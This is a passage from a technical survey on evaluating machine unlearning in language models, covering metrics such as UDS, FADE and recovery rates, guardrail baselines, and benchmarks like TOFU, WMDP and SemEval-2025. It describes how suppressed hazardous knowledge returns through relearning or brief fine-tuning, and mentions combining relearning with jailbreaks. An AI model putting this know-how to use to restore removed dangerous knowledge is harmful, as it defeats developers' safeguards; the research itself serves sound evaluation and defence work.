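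A filter could also do well in the ranking of unlearning methods that Dorna and colleagues built from their metrics. The ranking takes the harmonic mean of scores for memorization, privacy and utility. The unchanged model has a privacy score of 0.10 and a utility of 1.00. If evaluators gave a perfect filter full marks for memorization and kept the unchanged model's other two scores, it would get

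$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{0.10}+\frac{1}{1}}=0.25$$

That is better than five of the eight weight-editing methods, including NPO, which scored 0.15. The best method, a simplified form of NPO called SimNPO, scored 0.53. Without the privacy score, the filter would rank first.

The relearning formula has a similar gap. If the filter stays in place while the underlying model trains on the forget set, the system keeps refusing and its score does not change. The denominator of R then approaches zero, so the fraction grows without limit and R reaches its cap of 1. This would indicate perfect robustness, even though the filter had only hidden what the model relearned.

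Lee and colleagues, a different group from the one behind MUSE, changed the formula for another reason. They noticed that quantization can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score without any forgetting, and that the original formulas do not penalize such a drop. Their version of R penalizes a difference in either direction:

$$R_{\text{sym}}=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}-\Delta_{\text{ret}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}|+|\Delta_{\text{ret}}|}$$

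Δ is the change in a model's score during relearning. For a filter that never lets anything through, Δ_unl is zero, so R_sym is too. The filter's score on the metric therefore goes from the best possible to the worst.

### Moving activations from one model to another

Lee and colleagues also proposed the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which does not depend on what the unlearned model writes. It uses activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one layer's activations in a running model with those from another run and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. UDS requires the unlearned model, the retrained reference and the full model, which was trained on all the data.

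Take a TOFU answer that ends with the genre "historical fiction". The method has four steps:

1. The full model reads the question and the answer up to the genre. The tester records the log-probability it gives to "historical fiction".
2. The reference reads the same text. The tester copies its activations at one layer into the full model, whose later layers then predict the genre. The log-probability drops if the full model carried information at that layer that the reference lacks. The tester does this for every layer and keeps those where the drop exceeds 0.05.
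3. The tester repeats the second step with activations from the unlearned model. If that model has lost the fact, the drop should be as large as with the reference. If it still carries the fact, the full model's later layers can read it and the drop is small.
4. For each layer, the tester divides the second drop by the first. The score is the average of these ratios, with more weight on layers where the first drop was large.

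In symbols, the score for one question is

$$\mathrm{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l\cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l/\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l,\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l}$$

where Δ_l is the drop at layer l and clip keeps each ratio between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and a score of 1 means it is as absent as in the reference.

The next table gives the drops at five layers for a model trained by preference optimization to prefer refusals.

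| Layer | Drop with the reference | Drop with the unlearned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

The score over all layers is 0.209, so most of the fact was still there. An older technique, the logit lens, converts each layer's activations directly into word predictions. It gave an erasure score of 0.801, which would mean most of the fact had been erased. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had shifted the activations into a form that this direct conversion could not decode, although the model's later layers still could.

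Lee and colleagues compared UDS with 19 other metrics, using the same design of 60 models for faithfulness and 150 unlearned models for robustness. UDS had a faithfulness of 0.971, followed by the truth ratio at 0.947 and the logit lens at 0.927. Its robustness was 0.932, compared with 0.859 for extraction strength and 0.379 for the truth ratio. ROUGE had a faithfulness of 0.722 in this run, not 0.79, so small differences between metrics mean little. All the experiments used TOFU, and Lee and colleagues designed both UDS and the revised formulas for robustness. A test by other researchers on other data would be stronger evidence.

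### The depth score of filtered and edited models

UDS would distinguish filtering from unlearning. Input and output filters do not change a model's activations, so a filtered model would get the same score as the unchanged model. The unchanged model scored 0.002, and larger versions of it scored 0.008 and 0.000. A model that had never seen half of the forget set scored 0.496.

The models with edited weights scored higher. For each method, the table shows the version that Lee and colleagues chose as best based on its scores on other metrics.

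| Method | UDS |
|---|---|
| UNDIAL (training on predictions that mark down the correct word) | 0.871 |
| AltPO (training on invented alternative answers) | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | 0.739 |
| Preference optimization | 0.686 |
| RMU | 0.667 |
| NPO | 0.619 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained data | 0.515 |
| Training on refusals | 0.251 |

A threshold of 0.77 best separated the models that had learned the facts from those that had not. Only UNDIAL and AltPO are above it.

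Training on refusals came closest to a filter. Lee and colleagues examined one such model question by question and found an average score of 0.076. Yes-or-no questions averaged 0.624, but every other type, including names, book titles and biographical details, was below 0.05. They suggest that "I don't know" partly negates a yes or no but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name, so for names the training only changes the model's final output. On most questions, then, this model had learned to refuse but kept the facts almost as intact as a filter would.

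The higher scores need more careful interpretation, because UDS examines activations and not the weights that produce them. RMU scrambles activations, and copying these into the full model would spoil the full model's prediction whether or not the RMU model's weights still held the fact. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot distinguish between activations that match the reference and activations that deviate too far, because every ratio is capped at 1.

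Some guardrails might exploit the same weakness. GUARD-IT, which alters activations, might score well above zero if it stayed on during the test. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, lists activation editing and filters as methods that may suppress outputs but leave the underlying representation intact.

### Relearning from text that leaves out the answer

Relearning tests act on the weights. They are hard to interpret because a model trained on the forget set will learn it, whether or not unlearning left any trace of it. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by keeping the answers out of the training text. Three of the paper's four authors also worked with Thaker on the position paper about weak benchmarks.

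One of their experiments used Phi-1.5, a small open model that had learned all of TOFU and then unlearned ten authors by gradient ascent. They trained it further on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each of these authors, then asked for the other titles. One invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. Given the first title and asked for the second, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After 30 steps of training on text that contained only the first title, it answered "Le Petit Sultan".

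The control was a Phi-1.5 model that had not been trained on TOFU and was given the same text. The table shows how often each model produced a missing title.

| Steps of further training | 15 | 30 | 48 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that never learned TOFU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unlearned model | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

The control shows that the text did not give the titles away. The success rate later fell because the model started to imitate its new training text. After 48 steps, for example, it produced "Promise by the River Algiers". The percentages are rough because there were only ten authors, but a model that had lost the titles should not have produced any of them.

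Hu and colleagues got stronger results with memorized text. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel until its continuations had an average ROUGE-L overlap of 0.84 with the original. Gradient ascent reduced this to 0.19 and NPO to 0.03. They then trained the unlearned models on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, written by GPT-4 and containing nothing from the excerpt. The overlap rose again to 0.78 for gradient ascent and 0.72 for NPO. They tested only 15 passages, but general facts about the characters seem unlikely to have taught the models the novel's wording.

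A simpler experiment suggests how this happens. Hu and colleagues taught a model long lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" repeatedly appeared next to each other, and then made it unlearn them. They then trained it again on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names less probable but had not removed the association between them, so retraining on "Anthony" also brought back "Mark".

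The new text can be even less closely related. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) used RMU and LLMU to make two models unlearn general biology from Wikipedia articles, then trained the models on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions.

| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After training on web pages |
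|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |

The unlearned models scored far below the 25% expected from guessing because they often gave no usable answer. When they did answer, they were right between 34% and 57% of the time. Part of the recovery therefore came from giving usable answers more often, but a model that knew no biology would have reached only about 25%. Most of the recovery took 100 training steps, which seems too few to learn biology from random web pages. Doshi and Stickland conclude that these methods "learn a filter" and do not remove the information.

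### Facts that give no clue to one another

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should be no different from what they would have been had the year been 1949. More formally, if Y is the correct answer to a question, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method, removal requires

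$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a set of facts that say nothing about each other. That Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 gives no hint that Pac-Man came out in 1980. They make a model unlearn all the facts, train it again on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. If its accuracy on the remaining fifth recovers, the new training cannot have supplied those answers, so the model must have kept them. They express the result as

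$$\text{Recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The tests covered RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, and training on random wrong answers, mainly on Llama-3-8B. For facts the model learned in its original training, such as the dates of historical events, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Stronger unlearning did not help much. With RMU, accuracy on the dates was still recoverable even when unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained questions to 25%.

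The results were different for facts the model had learned in a short round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model invented names and birth years, then made it unlearn them. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%. A model that had never learned the birth years got 31.2% of the questions right after the same retraining. If the original model got nearly all of them right, 35% is close to the lowest possible recovery rate, and these two methods had removed almost everything the test could detect.

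An earlier version of the paper reported that retraining brought the birthdays back. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to discover that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. When they replaced the duplicates, retraining no longer brought the birthdays back for these two methods.

They also checked that the test can find knowledge they knew was hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. The facts therefore had to remain in the first half, behind something very like a built-in filter. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays was 35% after unlearning, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. But Deeb and Roger expect the test to fail if a model hides each fact in a different place, because uncovering some facts would then not uncover the others.

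Deeb and Roger also found that further training restored much of the hazardous knowledge that models had appeared to lose, as did Hu and colleagues.

### When the test teaches the answer

These results count against unlearning only if the further training reveals knowledge the model already had, rather than teaching it something new. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests do both. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, even though it had no forgotten knowledge of these authors to recover. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might have concluded that the unlearning had failed.

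Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in TOFU. For example, the wrong options might have a recognizable style, which a model could learn from one set of questions and use on another.

They raise the same objection to tests that search for a prompt that makes an unlearned model answer. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. Picking one of four options takes two bits, so such a prompt could in principle contain the answers to up to about 750 questions. But in the attack they criticize, the researchers fitted the prompt to fewer than ten questions, so the answers to hundreds of others had few ways to get into it.

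Relearning worked faster when the new text had the same format as the text used for unlearning. It also restored the models' ability to pick the right letter in multiple-choice questions much better than the probability they gave to the full written answer, especially after NPO. A recovery in multiple-choice accuracy may therefore overstate what a user could get the model to write.

Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained reference addresses much of the objection about added information. The tester gives both models the same further training, then compares their scores. Suppose the unlearned model ends at 70% and the reference at 45%. The reference could draw only on the new text and general knowledge, so the remaining 25 points must have another source, and knowledge left over from the forget set is the obvious candidate. Comparing final scores is safer than comparing gains, because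 an unlearned model that had been producing gibberish can gain a lot just by becoming fluent again, whereas the reference was fluent from the start.

Two of the experiments above included a similar control. Hu and colleagues' untrained model never produced a missing book title, and Deeb and Roger's never got far above chance on the birthdays. In both cases the new text supplied little or none of the missing information, so the objection does not explain the recovered titles or RMU's high recovery rate.

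Nobody has such a control for facts from a model's original training, because it would require a Llama model trained without any text about the twentieth century. The argument for those facts depends on which ones were chosen. Learning the years of 600 events may make it slightly easier to guess the year of another, but that is unlikely to account for a recovery of 88%. The biology experiment is more vulnerable to the objection, because web pages contain some biology and no control model was trained on them.

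A control also cannot fix the test's dependence on format, or turn a failure to recover knowledge into proof that it is gone.

### How far editing goes beyond filtering

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate can be used to compare weight editing with filtering. A filter leaves the original model unchanged, so the recovery rate once the filter is removed is 100% by definition. For facts from the original training, the edited models had recovery rates of at least 88%. On this evidence, weight editing removed at most about an eighth of the knowledge that a filter leaves in place, and possibly none of it.

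For invented facts taught by fine-tuning, some methods clearly did more than a filter. Two of the three methods in Deeb and Roger's experiment had recovery rates near the minimum, and most of those in Lee and colleagues' comparison had depth scores above 0.5, while a filter would score about zero. But TOFU and MUSE-News also teach their forget sets by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge taught this way is more superficial and easier to reverse, so success on these benchmarks may be weak evidence that a method can remove the knowledge developers most often want to remove.

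The two tests also rank the methods differently. RMU had a higher depth score than gradient ascent with training on retained data (0.667 against 0.515), but in the birthday experiment, the facts unlearned with RMU came back, while those unlearned with the other method mostly did not. The tests used different models, data and settings, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are consistent with the suspicion that scrambled activations inflate RMU's depth score.

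Even where editing only hides knowledge, it changes what someone has to do to get it back. A person with the weights can simply ignore a filter but has to train the model further to undo an edit, though as few as 100 steps on ordinary web pages can be enough. A filter can be the better defence when a company lets customers fine-tune a model through an interface without giving them the weights, as some do. A customer could undo an edit by fine-tuning, but the company's filter would still check every question and answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a guardrail could be a simple defence against their test, and that an attacker might then have to combine relearning with a jailbreak.

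## Proposed changes to unlearning evaluation and how far they have been adopted

Most proposals for better evaluation come from the researchers who exposed the weaknesses. The proposals address different failures, so which ones matter for a paper depends on what it claims its method does.

### Guardrails as baselines, and metrics that can handle them

In their March 2024 guardrail paper, Thaker and colleagues asked researchers to run prompts and filters alongside any new fine-tuning method. These baselines are easy to run and show whether a system that removes nothing can reach the same forgetting score. They don't provide a better measure of forgetting, though, and the outcome depends on how much effort goes into them. Two prompts, for example, gave very different results on WMDP. A careless prompt can make a new method look better than it is, just as a badly tuned competing method can.

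Another proposed change is that every metric should give a meaningful value for a guardrail, which TOFU's truth ratio does not when a filter blocks the correct answer. Fixing this makes it possible to compare a filter with a retrained model, but a well-defined metric can still give both the same score.

For that reason they also called for metrics that distinguish guardrails from fine-tuning by examining the weights. They argue that if researchers prefer fine-tuning but score only answers, the scores give them no incentive to improve it. A weight-based metric would fail if it rewarded any change in the weights, because a model trained to refuse has new weights but, by the depth score, retains most of its old facts. Relearning tests and depth scores are more useful because they measure the knowledge that remains in the model.

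### Changes to the benchmarks

The October 2024 position paper by Thaker and colleagues is mainly about how to build benchmarks. They recommend using several question formats, including some that developers have not seen. Short-answer questions without the usual header would have exposed the classifier that relied on the word "college". But developers can study any format once it is public, and Thaker and colleagues concede that it is hard to cover the formats users might choose.

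One proposal is for benchmarks to specify the data to forget, preferably data that the designers taught the model by fine-tuning, so that retraining is feasible. RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, illustrates the problem with not specifying it. A method has to remove what the model knows about a person but keep "neighbouring" knowledge, such as facts about that person's works. Unless the data to forget is defined, nobody can say how much neighbouring knowledge should disappear, and none of RWKU's own baselines did well at both removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest. Using fine-tuned data solves this problem, but Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts taught by fine-tuning are easier to remove than those from a model's original training.

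The guardrail paper deferred membership tests because they take too much compute on large forget sets. The position paper argues that they are practical on fine-tuning data, or with quantile regression, a newer technique that estimates how well a model would predict each text if it had not been trained on it. Membership tests can detect knowledge that an output filter hides, but GUARD-IT's results show that passing one does not prove the knowledge was removed.

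Thaker and colleagues also ask each paper to state its threat model, and suggest four things to specify:

- **Questions:** whether people ask ordinary questions, look for the most revealing natural ones, or corrupt the text deliberately.
- **Weights:** whether they can download the model or train it further.
- **Interface:** whether it returns only an answer or also the scores of possible next tokens, and how many questions it allows.
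- **Time:** whether they still have access to a version from before the unlearning.

Someone with access to the model from both before and after unlearning can compare the two and infer what the developer deleted. A fixed refusal makes this easy because the new version declines questions that the old one answered. Stating a threat model makes methods comparable, but its assumptions may still be unrealistic.

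The proposal to call the blocking of general topics "censorship" is part of the dispute over the word "unlearning". It is useful for evaluation because readers can tell from the label when to expect a comparison with a retrained model.

Thaker and colleagues ultimately want to rely less on benchmarks. In one form of exact unlearning, a developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that saw it. This procedure ensures removal, so no test has to detect it. Such methods work for smaller models but are mostly too slow or too large for language models. Another option, differential privacy, limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Extending that guarantee to many records at once can greatly reduce performance.

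### A declared reference model

Yoon and colleagues ask anyone who claims to have removed training data to name a reference model and say how they made it. Where retraining is too expensive, they accept a substitute: a model with only the fine-tuning repeated, a smaller retraining study, or the last checkpoint saved before training on the forget set. Researchers should also state what their substitute does not capture, since each misses something. The earlier checkpoint, for example, lacks everything the model learned later as well as the forget set.

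They would then judge both forgetting and utility by distance from the reference. To test for derived capabilities, the skills a model gained from the forget set, they recommend new tasks that share no questions with that set. For poisoned data, they would measure how often the attacker's trigger still works.

An unlearned model that closely matches one retrained without the deleted data may still disappoint the person who asked for deletion. The retrained model might output false claims about them, or true ones learned from other sources. Yoon and colleagues reply that a developer who wants the model to abstain in such cases has a different goal and should evaluate it separately.

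### Distances that depend on fixed answers

A reference model does not help much if the comparison uses the wrong answers. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.1-8B forget TOFU's 1% set. They report forget quality as a base-10 logarithm, so the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes −1.3. Forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still recited its training answers word for word. When they replaced the paraphrased answers in the test with the original ones, forget quality fell to −31.05.

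The model failed the test in both cases, so the rise does not show progress. The last figure, −31.05, is also odd. An exact test with 40 questions per model cannot go below about −23, so the figure cannot come from the 1% set's questions alone. The recited answers are stronger evidence.

Metrics can also indicate forgetting when the model still reveals the information. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), NPO lowered the probability of a TOFU answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and its ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20. The model had only reworded the answer, which still contained the sensitive detail, "English".

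Cho and colleagues propose FADE, a metric that uses answers the models write themselves. For each question, they sample 100 answers from the reference R and 100 from the unlearned model U, and calculate how probable each model finds both sets:

$$\mathrm{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_R}\!\left[\log\frac{p_R(x)}{p_U(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_U}\!\left[\log\frac{p_U(x)}{p_R(x)}\right]$$

Here x is an answer, and p_R and p_U are the probabilities the two models give it. A value of zero means the models behave identically on that question.

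Suppose the only possible answers about an author's genre are "historical fiction", which is correct, and "romance", and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. A model that still knows the fact might give the correct answer a probability of 0.9, while a model that avoids the fact might give that answer 0.1. Both models have a FADE of 0.88, so suppressing the fact too much scores as badly as not unlearning it at all.

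On TOFU, Cho and colleagues found that many methods left the model further from the reference than it had been before unlearning, even as forget quality improved. They also measured how much two models differ due to chance in training alone. A FADE value is hard to interpret without this measurement.

FADE would detect a filter that returns a fixed refusal, because such a system gives the reference's answers zero probability, which makes FADE's first term infinite. But FADE compares only behaviour, so a guardrail that imitated the reference well enough could pass.

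### Matching the evidence to the claim

Papers on unlearning make at least three different claims, and the recommendations together suggest what each one needs.

| Claim | Comparison | Metric | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of an interface cannot get the forgotten material | The whole system's answers with what it should withhold, under a stated threat model | Share of answers that reveal a forgotten fact, in held-out formats; accuracy on retained questions, alone and joined to forgotten ones | Unchanged model; prompt; input or output filter |
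| The model behaves like one retrained without the data | The unlearned model with a retrained reference | Distance in either direction, such as FADE, PrivLeak or the truth-ratio test; utility relative to the reference | Unchanged model; second reference trained with a different random seed; guardrail that imitates the reference |
| The released weights no longer carry the data's influence | The bare model with the reference, after the same further training | Difference in recovered facts; depth score; tests of derived capabilities | Unchanged model, which is all that remains of a guardrail once someone removes it |

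An example with invented results shows how the answers can differ. A developer trains a model on TOFU's 200 authors, then uses NPO to make it forget 20 of them.

For the claim about the interface, the developer assumes that users can write anything in any language but see only the answers. The test includes the 400 original forget questions and reworded, translated and multiple-choice versions. Graders check whether an answer gives the fact, not whether its words overlap. The NPO model reveals 4% of the facts on the original questions and 15% on the new versions. A keyword filter around the original model reveals 1% on the original questions and 30% on the new versions. NPO therefore protects better against varied questions. If the filter had done as well as NPO on both sets, NPO would have added nothing under this threat model.

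To check whether the unlearned model matches a retrained one, the developer fine-tunes two reference models on the other 180 authors, using different random seeds. With 400 questions, the truth-ratio test rejects a model if its curve is more than 0.096 from the reference curve. The two references are 0.05 apart, but the NPO model is 0.21 from the first reference, so it fails even though it seldom reveals anything.

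Before releasing the weights, the developer trains the NPO model, a reference model and the original model on questions about ten of the forgotten authors, then tests them on the other ten. The reference model answers 8% correctly, the NPO model 45% and the original 96%. Because the reference and NPO models were trained on the same questions, the 37-point gap between them suggests that NPO did not remove all the knowledge. The keyword filter would score 96%, because anyone with the weights can run the model without it. The developer can offer the NPO model through an interface but should not tell anyone who downloads it that the data are gone.

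### Guardrail baselines since 2024

At least one benchmark includes a prompting baseline. *RWKU* (2024), which appeared three months after the guardrail paper, has six baseline methods, including "a simple in-context unlearning method" that works through the prompt. More than half of its 13,131 forget questions are adversarial, including role-play prompts and questions in other languages. The in-context method did relatively well, as did gradient ascent and NPO, which edit the model's weights. These results were an early sign that RWKU's scores do not clearly separate prompting from weight editing.

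Deng and colleagues went furthest in 2025, with a prompt and an idealized filter in the same tables as the weight-editing methods.

Pan and Wang adopted the idea only in part. Their comparison of refusal rates includes two of Thaker and colleagues' guardrails, but their comparison of accuracy includes five weight-editing methods and only one guardrail, ICCU. They left the trained classifier out of the WMDP experiments because that benchmark has no labelled retain set, although Thaker and colleagues had used MMLU questions as one. Their evidence also falls short of their definition, which requires a system to behave as if the knowledge had never been available. A system that refuses to answer does not behave that way. They do say plainly that the knowledge stays in the weights.

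Dorna and colleagues compared eight weight-editing methods but no guardrails. They followed other recommendations more closely, using a retrained reference model, membership tests and relearning tests. Their memorization score still counts more forgetting as better. The reference model scores 0.31, and six of the eight methods score higher, with gradient ascent plus training on retained data reaching 0.97.

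### A competition that scores model files

*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that drew over 100 entries from 24 teams. Teams had to make models forget invented short stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. They developed their methods on public documents and submitted code. The organizers ran the code on private documents and scored the resulting models.

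This made it hard to fit a method to the test documents. The organizers' description of the challenge has no rule about filters, but they scored the model files, so the procedure could assess a refusal trained into the weights but not a filter outside the model.

The final score is the plain average of three parts: forgetting and retention on the documents, a membership score, and accuracy on MMLU. The membership score is

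$$1-2\,|\mathrm{AUC}-0.5|$$

which is 1 when the test cannot tell forgotten biographies from unseen ones and 0 when it separates them perfectly. The table gives the three best results for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Team | Documents | Membership | MMLU | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
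| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |

Ramakrishna and colleagues take ZJUKLAB's membership score as a sign that the information was still partly in the model. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) argues that membership and ROUGE-based scores alone are not enough to evaluate unlearning.

A perfect filter around the original model would have done slightly better than ZJUKLAB. The organizers set a minimum MMLU accuracy of 0.371, or 75% of the original model's, so the original scored about 0.495. With full marks on the documents and zero for membership, the filter's final score would be

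$$\frac{1+0+0.495}{3}\approx 0.498$$

or second place. The membership test would have caught the filter, but a plain average lets the other two parts make up for a zero. A harmonic mean, which Dorna and colleagues use, would have given it a final score of zero.

The four baselines that the organizers supplied all edit the weights, and none of the competition's metrics uses a retrained reference.

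### Unlearning for models that read images

Newer work on models that process images as well as text also omits guardrails. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026), a framework, describes methods that leave the weights unchanged as a separate category, but all ten methods it compares edit the weights. It does include a retrained reference, as well as relearning and membership tests. Its Forget Quality combines several measures instead of using TOFU's p-value, and its overall score is the average of the other three columns.

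| Model | Forget Quality | Utility | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 |
| Retrained reference | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained data | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 |
| MIP-Editor (edits selected neurons) | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 |

The retrained reference model beats the untouched model by only 0.009 on Forget Quality, while the best method beats the reference by 0.085. A high Forget Quality score therefore does not show that a model resembles a retrained one. The untouched model also has a better overall score than three of the ten methods. A filter that left utility and robustness unchanged would need to raise Forget Quality only from 0.687 to about 0.762 to lead the table.

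Chen and colleagues also selected the best-scoring version of each method on the same data they used to report results, which is the kind of fitting to the test that the position paper had warned against. In their check of 13 metrics, BLEU, which counts overlapping words, was the most reliable overall. They compared models trained with and without the target knowledge but did not include a guardrail, whose refusals would bring BLEU close to zero whatever the model knew.

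### Where practice has not changed

Thaker and colleagues' count of 72 papers covers only 2024, so the evidence on later practice consists of examples. Several still use the old scoring. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) measures forgetting on RWKU with ROUGE-L and treats lower scores as better, although RWKU has no retrained reference model to show how low the score should be. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses ROUGE-L overlap with the correct answers.

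Relearning tests have spread further. *RepSelect* (2026) adds one to RWKU. After a model has unlearned ten people from 801 passages, an attacker trains it further on about half of those passages. This tests the weights, which a ROUGE score cannot do. But the attacker's passages are about the same ten people and may contain some of the answers, and no retrained model is available to measure how much a model would learn from the passages alone.

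The terminology has hardly changed. A privacy think tank's report on a July 2025 roundtable (FPF, 2025) counts input and output filters as parts of an AI system and says that unlearning, broadly defined, "may act on any element of the overall system".
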